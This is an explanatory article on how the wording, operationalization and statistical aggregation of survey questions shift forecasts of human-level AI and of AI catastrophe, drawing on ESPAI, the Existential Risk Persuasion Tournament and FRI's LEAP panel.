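# How Much AI Risk Forecasts Depend on Question Wording and Operationalization

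## How a forecasting question is built

AI risk forecasting puts dates and probabilities on the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence and on the harm it might do. AI researchers, economists, skilled amateur forecasters and sometimes the general public provide these forecasts by answering surveys or competing in tournaments. Newspapers and governments then repeat the results as single numbers. For example, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents' pooled answers gave a 50% chance that machines could outdo humans at every task by 2047. The median respondent (the middle one, with all answers in order) gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

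Those numbers would often have been different if the questions had been slightly different. Grace and colleagues found this effect so strong in their own data that they treat it as a reason to doubt the pooled answer to any single question.

### Who asks

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the largest survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group, ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 edition, it emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, offered them $50 each, and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The respondents know AI well but have no special record as forecasters, and their payment did not depend on being right.

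The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk with "superforecasters", people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Participants gave probabilities, wrote out their reasons and earned money for persuading one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side.

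FRI's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. FRI plans to survey the same people every month for at least three years, so it can track how each person's views change. It pays prizes for accurate forecasts.

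The rest of the forecasts come from public platforms. On Metaculus, anyone can post a probability on a public question. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the crowd's probability.

### From a worry to a question

Two people can both answer yes to "Will AI cause a disaster?" while one is thinking of mass unemployment and the other of human extinction. To get a forecast that anyone can check, a question writer has to turn a concern like this into a definite event. Researchers call this operationalization, and it takes about six decisions.

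The question writer first chooses an event, such as mass death, and then decides what counts as AI causing it. The cause could be a terrorist who used a chatbot to design a pathogen, a military system that misfired, or an AI that its makers could no longer control. ESPAI asked some respondents for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment of humanity, and others for the probability that human inability to control AI would do so.

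The next step is to set a threshold for what counts as the event. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) describes how his team split "existential catastrophe" into two sets of questions. For the XPT, a catastrophe meant at least 10% of humans dying within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Forecasts depend heavily on the threshold. According to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, from all causes. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

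A forecasting question also needs a deadline. Without one, nobody can settle the question as "no", because the event could still happen later. XPT participants forecast what would happen by dates such as 2100. ESPAI's main extinction question had no deadline, but in 2023 ESPAI gave a separate group a version with the deadline "within the next 100 years".

Many questions also include a condition that the respondent must assume. For one of its timeline questions, AI Impacts told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", which rules out war and collapse. Elsewhere it asked them to assume that human-level machines will exist and then judge whether the result would be good or bad. A person who gives disaster a 10% chance on that assumption, but gives the machines only a 60% chance of ever arriving, puts the chance of disaster by that route at 6%. Quoting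 the 10% without the assumption overstates that forecast by two-thirds.

The writer must also choose an answer scale. Respondents might type a percentage, state odds such as 1 in 1,000, tick a band such as "41–60%", or name a year. LEAP's panellists give probabilities for yes-or-no events and a range of values for quantities.

Finally, a question needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether and when the event counts as having happened. These should name the data or the people used to settle the question. Murphy and colleagues explain that forecasters read an ambiguous question differently, and afterwards people with opposite views can each claim to have been right. Even with careful drafting, they had to drop a question on AI use in school lessons because too many panellists had misread it.

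The worry has now become a question people can forecast, such as "Before 2100, will at least 10% of the people then alive die within five years, with AI systems as the main cause, as judged by a named panel?" But this question would resolve as "no" if AI systems held permanent power over humans and killed nobody, which is the outcome some of the people with the original worry had in mind.

A single forecasting question can involve many choices. In spring 2026 FRI asked LEAP's panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches people across most mental work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional, at the 2025 standard, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical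 occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The deadline is 2100, and the event counts if more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that AGI exists. Changing any of these numbers would change the event being forecast. A footnote to the same announcement summarises the definition as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a harder test than the one the panel answered.

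### Probabilities and curves

A probability forecast states how confident someone is that an event will happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events to which she gives a 30% probability will happen. When an event could happen at any time, she can give her forecast as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve that shows the probability that the event has happened by each year. Here is a hypothetical forecaster's CDF for when machines will be able to do every office job.

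| By the end of | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2075 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it has happened | 10% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 75% |

The curve can only rise or stay flat, because whatever has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The difference between two entries is the chance that the event happens between their dates, so this forecaster gives 20% to the 2040s. Her curve stops short of 100% because she thinks there is a one in four chance that the event will not happen this century.

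A researcher can ask about this curve in two ways. In a fixed-years question, the researcher names a year and the forecaster gives a probability, such as 30% by 2040. In a fixed-probabilities question, the researcher names a probability and the forecaster gives a year, such as 2050 for 50%. Both answers are points on the same curve, so a consistent forecaster will give the same curve whichever type of question is used. A forecaster who says 30% by 2040 but on another day puts the 50% point in 2035 is inconsistent, because the probability that an event has happened by a given year can't drop from 50% to 30% five years later.

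AI Impacts used both forms in ESPAI. Half the respondents named the years in which a milestone would reach a 10%, 50% and 90% probability. The other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, except that one headline question used 40 years instead of 50, an error from an early edition that the researchers kept for comparability. Each person saw only one form, so the survey can compare answers between the groups but can't test whether an individual is consistent. Because respondents were assigned at random, the two groups should hold similar beliefs, and their pooled curves should match apart from sampling noise. Instead, the fixed-years group gave later dates, as in the earlier surveys.

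Grace and colleagues removed answers from 196 people who mistakenly gave probabilities that fell as the years went on. Others wrote "never" for the year in which a milestone becomes 90% likely. That answer is coherent for anyone whose curve levels off below 90%, like the invented one above. The researchers entered it as 100 million years.

Fixed-probabilities questions can also ask for a quantity instead of a date. LEAP's panellists gave 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The medians across experts were 9%, 18% and 28%. A person who gave exactly those answers thinks there is a 25% chance that the share will be 9% or less.

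A forecast curve can also be conditional in a way that is easy to miss. FRI asked its AGI question in two parts: the probability that the event happens before 2100, and the year it happens, assuming it does. The median expert gave 80% and 2050, and the announcement's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast. Someone who held exactly those two views would put only 40% on AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%). The experts' median answer for the 75% point, under the same assumption, was 2065, which gives 60% (80% of 75%). If this person's probability rises linearly between the two dates, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

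### Three ways to change a question

When two surveys disagree, it helps to know what differed between them.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by rewording a question without changing its logical meaning. "How likely is it to happen by 2050?" and "How likely is it not to happen by 2050?" concern the same event, so a person who answers 40% to one should answer 60% to the other. Fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions are related in the same way. Because one answer determines the other, mismatched answers are inconsistent, whatever happens with AI.

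Changing how a question is operationalized changes the event being forecast. The XPT's experts gave 20% to catastrophe and 6% to extinction, which is consistent because every extinction is also a catastrophe, while many catastrophes would leave survivors. Consistency requires only that the probability of extinction not exceed that of catastrophe. The size of the gap reflects the forecasters' beliefs about the world and is often informative.

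The researcher can also keep the event the same and change the form, by altering the scale, the order of the questions or the information printed beside them. Suppose a respondent thinks the chance of some disaster is 1 in 50,000 and the form has a slider that moves in whole percentage points. She must enter 0 or 1, and neither matches her belief. So different answers on two scales do not by themselves show that anyone was inconsistent. If each form lets her enter her exact estimate and the estimate still shifts, she is inconsistent, and the shift is a framing effect in the strict sense. It can be hard to tell which has happened, as in one public survey where estimates of the risk of extinction from AI fell to 1 in 15 million when the form listed example odds for rare events.

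Background figures are also part of a forecasting question. LEAP's panellists saw a baseline of 2% for the share of work hours that AI assisted in late 2024. A later version of the source paper gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%, and nobody knows how much higher the forecasts would have been if the panellists had seen that figure.

ESPAI asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they could do every *occupation*. The forecast date for occupations was more than sixty years later. If the two are the same event, Grace and colleagues write, the gap looks like a framing effect. But only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed, and only the occupation question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers. Respondents may also have thought of adoption when they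 read about occupations, although the instructions told them to think about feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), makes the same mistake when it describes the occupation estimate as requiring economic deployment.

The same review concludes that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement over AGI dates but leave much of it unexplained, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

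### Why nobody can mark the answers yet

Two wordings of a question can be compared by which one produces better forecasts. This is simple once the outcome is known, but it hardly works for disasters decades away. A standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If one person gives a 5% probability to a catastrophe by 2100, another gives 1%, and no catastrophe happens, they score 0.0025 and 0.0001. The scores differ by only 0.0024 and can't be calculated until 2100. If the event is extinction and it happens, no one will be alive to calculate them.

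Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve within a year or two can be scored firmly but may have little to do with the danger, while the questions that everyone cares about may take decades to settle. They propose asking both kinds together and using short-term events as early indicators of a larger development that nobody can yet measure. Good indicators, they say, correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with one another, so that each adds new information. The XPT followed this plan. FRI asked dozens of shorter-run questions alongside the ones about 2100, and intends to check in the coming decades whether people who were accurate about 2024 were also accurate about 2030 and 2050.

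The method relies on the judgment that an indicator bears on the danger, and on the assumption that skill at forecasting next year carries over to forecasting the end of the century. Early evidence gives little help in testing that assumption. After the first XPT questions came due, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, so the scores could not show whether the worried or the unworried forecasters deserve more trust.

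## Timeline questions: randomised wording experiments on AI researchers

Nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI, but researchers can test whether wording affects them by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. AI Impacts did this in all three editions of ESPAI, and Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues did the same in a separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

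### The surveys and their wordings

All four surveys went to people who had recently published at leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first edition of ESPAI, which was sent to 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. The later surveys drew on the same two conferences, and the 2023 edition added four more.

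| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Pooled 50% date, every task | Pooled 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2060 | none reported |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Only some of the respondents answered each question. In 2023, 1,714 people forecast when machines would do every task, and 774 forecast when machines would do every occupation. Zhang and colleagues could use only 296 of their 524 replies, mostly because 214 people had skipped the forecasting questions.

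About four in five of the people contacted never replied. After the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. This is a reason to doubt that the forecast dates represent the whole field, but it matters much less for the wording experiments, because people were randomly assigned to a wording after they had agreed to take part.

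For the task question, AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". For the occupation question, it called a job fully automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour (FAOL) would arrive when every job was fully automatable. In 2023, AI Impacts told respondents in both versions to ignore roles where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

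Zhang and colleagues set a lower bar. Their machines had to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each one, and did not have to be cheaper. Their pooled date was 2060, slightly later than the 2058 they got by re-analysing the 2016 ESPAI answers with their own method, although an easier milestone should come sooner. This comparison is loose because the two surveys asked different people, three years apart. Zhang and colleagues also asked 2016 respondents the original ESPAI question again, and could match 49 people across the two surveys. Their pooled date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to distinguish this change from chance. If researchers had come to expect dates that much later, the lower bar could have hidden the shift. Otherwise there is little sign that respondents adjusted their dates to the definition.

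### Dates or probabilities

ESPAI asked for dates in its fixed-probabilities questions and for probabilities in its fixed-years questions. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) took medians of the raw 2023 answers, before any curve fitting. These medians give the results of a small two-by-two experiment.

| Version | What respondents gave | Median answers |
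|---|---|---|
| Every task, fixed probabilities | Years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90% | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| Every task, fixed years | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |
| Every occupation, fixed probabilities | Years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90% | 40, 70 and 100 years |
| Every occupation, fixed years | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | 0%, 2% and 10% |

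The median respondent asked for dates put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, in 2043. The median respondent asked for probabilities gave HLMI only a 30% chance within 20 years, and did not reach 50% until 40 years out, in 2063. The 10% point also came earlier when respondents gave dates, at five years rather than ten. In the pooled curves that Grace and colleagues published, the 50% point is 17 years away for the fixed-probabilities group, who gave dates, and 34 years away for the fixed-years group, who gave probabilities.

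The effect also appears for nearer, more concrete milestones, such as when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson, one of the jobs in the survey. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2043. Adamczewski found that in the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or an earlier year when asked when the chance would reach 50%. Grace and colleagues had already found the effect in every prediction question they asked in 2016, and in their pilot studies.

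The size of this effect varies between surveys. In a 2016 regression that controlled for respondents' sex, seniority, citations and region, people who gave dates had HLMI timelines roughly 30% shorter than people who gave probabilities. This result was only just statistically significant, and the regional differences were much larger. The pooled forecast was 30 years for people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found that asking for dates instead of probabilities shortened timelines by 57%. When they included both respondents' characteristics and survey features in one model, the form of the question was the only significant predictor.

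Question format also affects comparisons with older surveys. According to Grace and colleagues, the surveys of HLMI timelines shortly before theirs used fixed-probabilities questions, while psychologists who study forecasting have used fixed years. The fixed-probabilities format probably explains some of the early dates in those older surveys.

It is unclear why the two forms give different answers. Respondents may be influenced by the numbers printed on the form. Someone with no firm view could enter low, middling and higher figures for 10, 20 and 40 years, whatever the event, and the answers of 10%, 30% and 50% fit that pattern. But people who got the occupation question on the same form typically wrote 0%, 2% and 10%, so the event also affected their answers.

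Overconfidence can't be the main cause of the difference between the two groups. People who give a range that should contain the answer 80% of the time usually make it too narrow, and the fixed-probabilities form asks for such a range, from the 10% date to the 90% date. But a range that was merely too narrow would start too late and end too early, whereas ESPAI's fixed-probabilities group put the 10% point earlier than the other group did, at 5 years rather than 10.

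The fixed-probabilities form also assumes that the chance will reach 90% some day. A sceptic given this form has to invent a date or write "never", while a sceptic given the fixed-years form can enter a small number. Adamczewski's figures fit this account at the sceptical end. At least 15% of the fixed-years group gave HLMI a chance of 10% or less within 40 years, while 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 10% point no more than 20 years away. But this account doesn't explain why the medians also differed, since the median respondent was not a sceptic of this kind. Perhaps naming a date makes people picture the event happening, which makes it seem more likely. Nobody has tested this on AI researchers.

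### Tasks or occupations

The choice between "every task" and "every occupation" makes an even bigger difference. On the fixed-probabilities form, the median answer for when the chance would reach 50% was 20 years away for tasks and 70 years away for occupations. On the fixed-years form, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. The pooled forecasts for 2023 are 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 77 years in 2016 (45 and 122 years ahead) and 104 years in 2022.

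On a literal reading, the occupation date should be no later than the HLMI date. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up any job. The occupation wording is arguably looser, since it only requires that suitable machines "could be built" for each job. Consistent respondents would therefore give full automation of labour at least as high a probability as HLMI in every year.

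The date 2116 is also less certain than it looks. The fixed-years form went no further than 50 years ahead, to 2073, and the median answer for that year was 10% and the average 25%. The date at which this half of the sample reaches 50% therefore comes from extending the curve that the researchers fitted to their answers well beyond the years they were asked about. The 50-year difference between the raw medians on the fixed-probabilities form is a safer measure of the gap than the 69 years between the pooled dates.

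Articles citing the survey have mostly reported only the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for human-level AI, of which six gave only the task date and one gave both dates. Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of one event and argues for a single merged estimate, which comes out at 2073.

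### Why the occupation date is later

Besides the noun, the two versions differed in that only the task group saw the instruction about disruption to science, and only the occupation group answered the series of questions about particular jobs. The nouns could also have brought different kinds of work to mind. The random split shows that these differences together had a large effect, but it can't show which of them caused it.

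The disruption instruction can explain only a small part of the gap, judging by a rough test on the raw answers. On the fixed-years form, the average chance within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for full automation. Suppose both groups had the same event in mind, and the occupation group gave lower numbers only because they allowed for war, collapse or some other disruption to science. If people's views about disruption are unrelated to their views about AI, the occupation group would have put the chance of avoiding such a disruption at about 35% (12.3% divided by 34.7%). That leaves about a 65% chance of a disaster large enough to block full automation before 2043. The 10-year answers, 18.3% and 6.0%, imply a 67% chance before 2033. It is hard to believe that AI researchers in 2023 were so pessimistic about the next ten years.

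Grace and colleagues also suggest, based on their own question testing, that respondents thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Other answers in the survey are evidence against this. Respondents who forecast particular physical tasks did not expect automation to take very long. Their pooled 50% date was 17 years ahead for a machine that could wire a new house, and under ten years ahead for one that could fold laundry as well as a shop worker. AI Impacts also asked the occupation group to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, which is in or near the respondents' own field, with 91 answers. The sciences had 77, and healthcare, which includes surgeons, had 56.

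Some of the delay could be due to respondents forecasting when automation would be adopted rather than when it would be feasible, since "full automation of labor" sounds like an economic change. But this explanation doesn't fit the 2016 answers about AI research well. Respondents forecasting adoption should have expected AI research to be one of the first jobs automated, since the employers would be the laboratories that built the machines. Yet the median forecast for that job was between 80 and 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied.

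Those figures also show that the gap does not depend on the word "every". The 2016 respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do all tasks within 45 years, but put the automation of one particular job much later. Presumably few people who read "every task" thought of running a research project.

The questions before the occupation question probably made the difficult jobs easier to think of. Respondents first estimated when four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automatable. They then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it, before saying when all jobs would be automatable. The task group had no such preparation in 2016, because the HLMI question came near the start of the questionnaire and the questions about narrow tasks came near the end.

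Psychologists call this unpacking. According to support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people judge an event more likely when its description lists ways it could happen. Here, the unpacked event is a failure to automate everything. Someone who has just thought about surgeons, AI researchers and one job that is especially hard to automate has several concrete reasons to think that some human work will remain in 2050.

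The changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys are consistent with respondents dating full automation by the hardest job they had just thought of. In the fixed-probabilities group, the 50% date for full automation moved about 38 years earlier, and the date for the job that respondents had named as one of the last to be automated moved about 32 years earlier. The HLMI date moved about 12 years earlier. But the uncertainty ranges for the first two figures are wide (13 to 62 years and 5 to 59 years), so this evidence is only suggestive.

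AI Impacts could separate these explanations with an experiment that independently varies the noun (tasks or occupations), the preliminary questions about jobs and the disruption instruction, making eight versions. The 2,488 people who answered one question or the other in 2023 would have been enough for about 310 per version, more than the 202 who answered the occupation question in 2022.

### Whether the two events differ

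Respondents can consistently expect HLMI decades before full automation if they read "task" as something short and well specified, such as translating a document or fixing a bug, which is one natural reading. A job also involves deciding which tasks to do, dealing with vague instructions, keeping a project going for months and taking responsibility when it fails. A machine might therefore beat people at every item on a list of tasks and still be unable to do the job. On this reading, the gap between the two forecasts would reflect what researchers find hard to automate.

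Grace and colleagues reply that an occupation is most naturally either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task has already automated every occupation or is close to doing so. The wording supports them, because the definition of full automation requires machines to be able "to carry out the task", where "the task" means the occupation. Planning a project and answering for its results also seem to count among "every task" if people are paid to do them. The researchers concede, in an earlier version of the paper, that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable, and they say that they don't know what causes the gap.

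Grace and colleagues have the better case about what the words mean, but that doesn't show how respondents understood them. In 2023 the pooled 50% date for a machine that could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics was 27 years ahead, three years after the date for HLMI. This also suggests that respondents did not take "every task" literally, although a respondent might argue that such problems don't count, because no human worker had solved them either. But if "task" means something short and well specified, then 2047 is not a forecast of machines that can replace workers, although people usually quote it as one.

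### Forecasts since 2023

AI Impacts repeated the same wordings, which may let its surveys measure change over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts ran a significance test within the fixed-probabilities group, and neither shift there appeared to be due to chance. The expansion from two venues to six does not seem to explain the shifts, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample gave similar answers to everyone else.

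The wording affects the trend as well as the level. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date, from the task question, moved only from 2061 to 2060, while the full-automation date, from the occupation question, moved 26 years later. The task question alone would suggest that opinion was stable, and the occupation question alone that researchers were growing more sceptical, though the occupation question had only 97 answers in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

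The 2023 survey is now three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", replying to a forum post that asked for newer evidence (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). As of October 2025, when AI Impacts posted answers to common questions about its survey methods, its blog listed no results from the 2024 round.

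Other forecasts have since moved earlier. Grace and colleagues note that the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel, surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026, had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. These forecasts come from different people answering different questions, so they can't be used to update ESPAI's figures. But they suggest that 2047 is best read as a record of what AI researchers thought in October 2023, and that the same people would probably name an earlier date today.

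### Which version is more accurate

A wording experiment can show that at least one group's answers are inaccurate, but not which group's. In 2017 Grace and colleagues wrote that earlier forecasting studies had documented the difference between answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, but offered "no clear guidance on which framing leads to more accurate predictions". They don't claim to know which is more accurate in their reports on the later surveys either.

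Once the forecast dates for enough of ESPAI's narrower milestones have passed, researchers may be able to check which question form gave better forecasts. AI Impacts used the same random split for its questions about laundry, computer games and high-school essays, and most of those have pooled 50% dates within ten years of the survey. A form that does better on laundry might still do worse on HLMI, where respondents have much less evidence to draw on.

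Grace and colleagues currently give the two forms equal weight. In the 2023 answers, the 50% point for HLMI was 2040 using only the fixed-probabilities form and 2057 using only the fixed-years form. Combining them gave the published date of 2047. Equal weighting is sensible if the forms err in opposite directions, because the errors partly cancel, but if one form is about right and the other is badly off, averaging moves the estimate away from the truth.

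## How the analysis of the answers moves the headline year

AI Impacts calculated the published HLMI date of 2047 from the three points on a curve that each respondent gave. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines this "aggregate forecast" as the average of the curves fitted to the individual responses. The analyst's choices of curve type, method of combining the curves and questions to pool can change the date even if the answers stay the same.

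In December 2024, Adamczewski published a reanalysis of the 2023 answers using code he rewrote from scratch. His preferred version gives a 50% chance of full automation by 2073, 26 years later than the usual figure of 2047.

### From three points to a curve

A respondent who gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50 has said nothing directly about the years in between. The analyst needs those years, because half the respondents named dates and the other half named probabilities, and the two sets of answers can't be combined until each person has a full curve. Grace and colleagues fill the gaps with a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Its CDF is

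F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

where t is the number of years since the survey and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The analyst can adjust two numbers. The scale, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape, k, sets how lopsided it is. A computer searches for the values that bring the curve closest to the person's three points.

A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, k and θ, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. Changing θ multiplies every year by the same factor, so the ratio between the 10% year and the 50% year depends only on k. Those two years therefore fix both parameters, which determine the curve's 90% year regardless of what the respondent wrote. If someone answers 10, 20 and 120 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% points, the gamma curve through the first two reaches 90% after about 35 years. The curve through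 the last two matches the 120-year answer but puts the 10% point about eight months away.

Most answers are easier to fit. On the fixed-probabilities form, the median HLMI answers were 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. A gamma curve through the last two reaches 10% at about five and a half years. Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable but that more than 15% of fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance above 99.9%, which changed the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1.

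The poor fits come from the rule that defines "closest". Earlier analyses minimised the squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities. Under that rule, a curve that reaches 100% at the 90% point is off by only 10 percentage points there, while a curve that misses the middle point can be off by up to 40. So the fitted curve often matches two points and misses the third, which in Adamczewski's worst cases was always the 10% or the 90% point. He argues for the log loss, −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)] summed over the three points, where p is the stated probability and q the fitted one. This penalty grows without limit as q approaches 100% while p stays at 90%.

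He also tried replacing the gamma with "flexible" curves of his own design, which pass through all three points. Neither change moved the combined curve much, nor did using other standard families such as the Weibull. Part of the reason is that averaging shrinks individual errors. If 15% of the curves were each 10 points too high in some year, the average would be only 1.5 points too high. But some of the gamma's errors are consistently in one direction, and Adamczewski writes that he doesn't fully understand why they affect the combined curve so little.

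### Averaging the curves or taking the median

The method of combining respondents' curves makes a bigger difference. For each calendar year, Grace and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of everyone's probabilities, while Adamczewski takes the median, and the two can be far apart.

| Probability by the end of | 2030 | 2050 | 2070 | 2090 | 2110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
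| B | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| D | 0% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| E | 0% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **Mean** | 30% | 41% | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| **Median** | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |

The mean reaches 50% in 2070 and the median in 2090. A and B are nearly certain of an early date, which raises the mean, but the median doesn't depend on how confident they are. By 2110 the mean is the lower of the two, because E's doubts reduce it without affecting the median. The median curve is therefore steeper, rising from 20% to 80% between 2070 and about 2105, while the mean passes 20% before 2030 and doesn't reach 80% until 2110.

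Adamczewski found the same crossing in all six questions he plotted (HLMI, full automation and the four named jobs). It was most extreme for full automation, where most respondents gave very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060 and a few gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers split into a large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Even in 2500, when most respondents' curves are close to 100%, a minority's low answers keep the mean well below the median.

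A mean of probabilities is the chance you would give if you picked a respondent at random and adopted that person's view. It reflects the views of a minority who expect the event soon, which matters to anyone planning for an early arrival. The median limits the effect of a few extreme answers. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He chose it for convenience, because taking the median probability in each year gives the same curve as taking the median year at each probability. He believed this was a theorem but had not looked for a proof. The two curves match because anyone whose curve is above 50% in 2060 must have reached 50% before 2060, so the point with half the curves above it also has half the curves to its left.

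The mean of several forecasts depends on whether you average the probabilities or the quantiles (here, the years at each probability). *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates this with two bell curves centred on 1 and 3, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.5. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution with two peaks, one near each original centre. Averaging the quantiles with equal weights gives a single bell curve centred on 2, where neither original put much probability. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, suggests using both methods because each can add insight.

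Averaging the years in the ESPAI answers does not work because dates have no upper limit. On the fixed-probabilities form, the mean answer for when full automation becomes 50% likely was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. With "never" counted as 100 million years, three such answers among about 380 people are enough to produce a mean of that size. Averaging the probabilities instead avoids this problem, since an answer of "never" counts as a probability near zero.

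### The geometric mean of odds

Some forecasting researchers recommend another way of combining probabilities, the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n people and converts the result back to a probability. This method gives more weight to extreme answers. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1% and 10% have an arithmetic mean of 5.5% and a geometric mean of odds of about 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%.

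The method fails if anyone answers 0% or 100%. It multiplies odds, and the odds for 0% are zero, so one such answer sets the whole group's forecast to 0%. The odds for 100% are infinite, so one such answer sets the forecast to 100%. If both answers appear, the product is undefined. Both are common in the ESPAI data, where at least half of the fixed-years group gave full automation a 0% chance within ten years. Fitted curves can also produce values of exactly 100%, because computers can store a number as small as 10⁻¹⁸ but round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to 1.

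An analyst can get around this by winsorizing, which means replacing every answer beyond some limit with the limit itself. But the result then depends on the limits chosen. For the five invented respondents in 2030, with answers of 90%, 60% and three zeros, limits of 10% and 90% give a combined forecast of 31%, limits of 1% and 99% give 10%, and limits of 0.1% and 99.9% give 3%. Adamczewski rejects winsorizing for headline figures for this reason, but he uses it to show how the arithmetic mean behaves. On the HLMI and full-automation answers, the arithmetic mean roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with limits of 10% and 90%. In effect, the arithmetic mean treats an answer of 1% almost like an answer of 10%, which is odd in a survey that asked half its respondents to name their own 10% and 90% points.

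### How much each choice moved the date

Adamczewski's comparison gives these years for a 20%, 50% and 80% chance.

| Version | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

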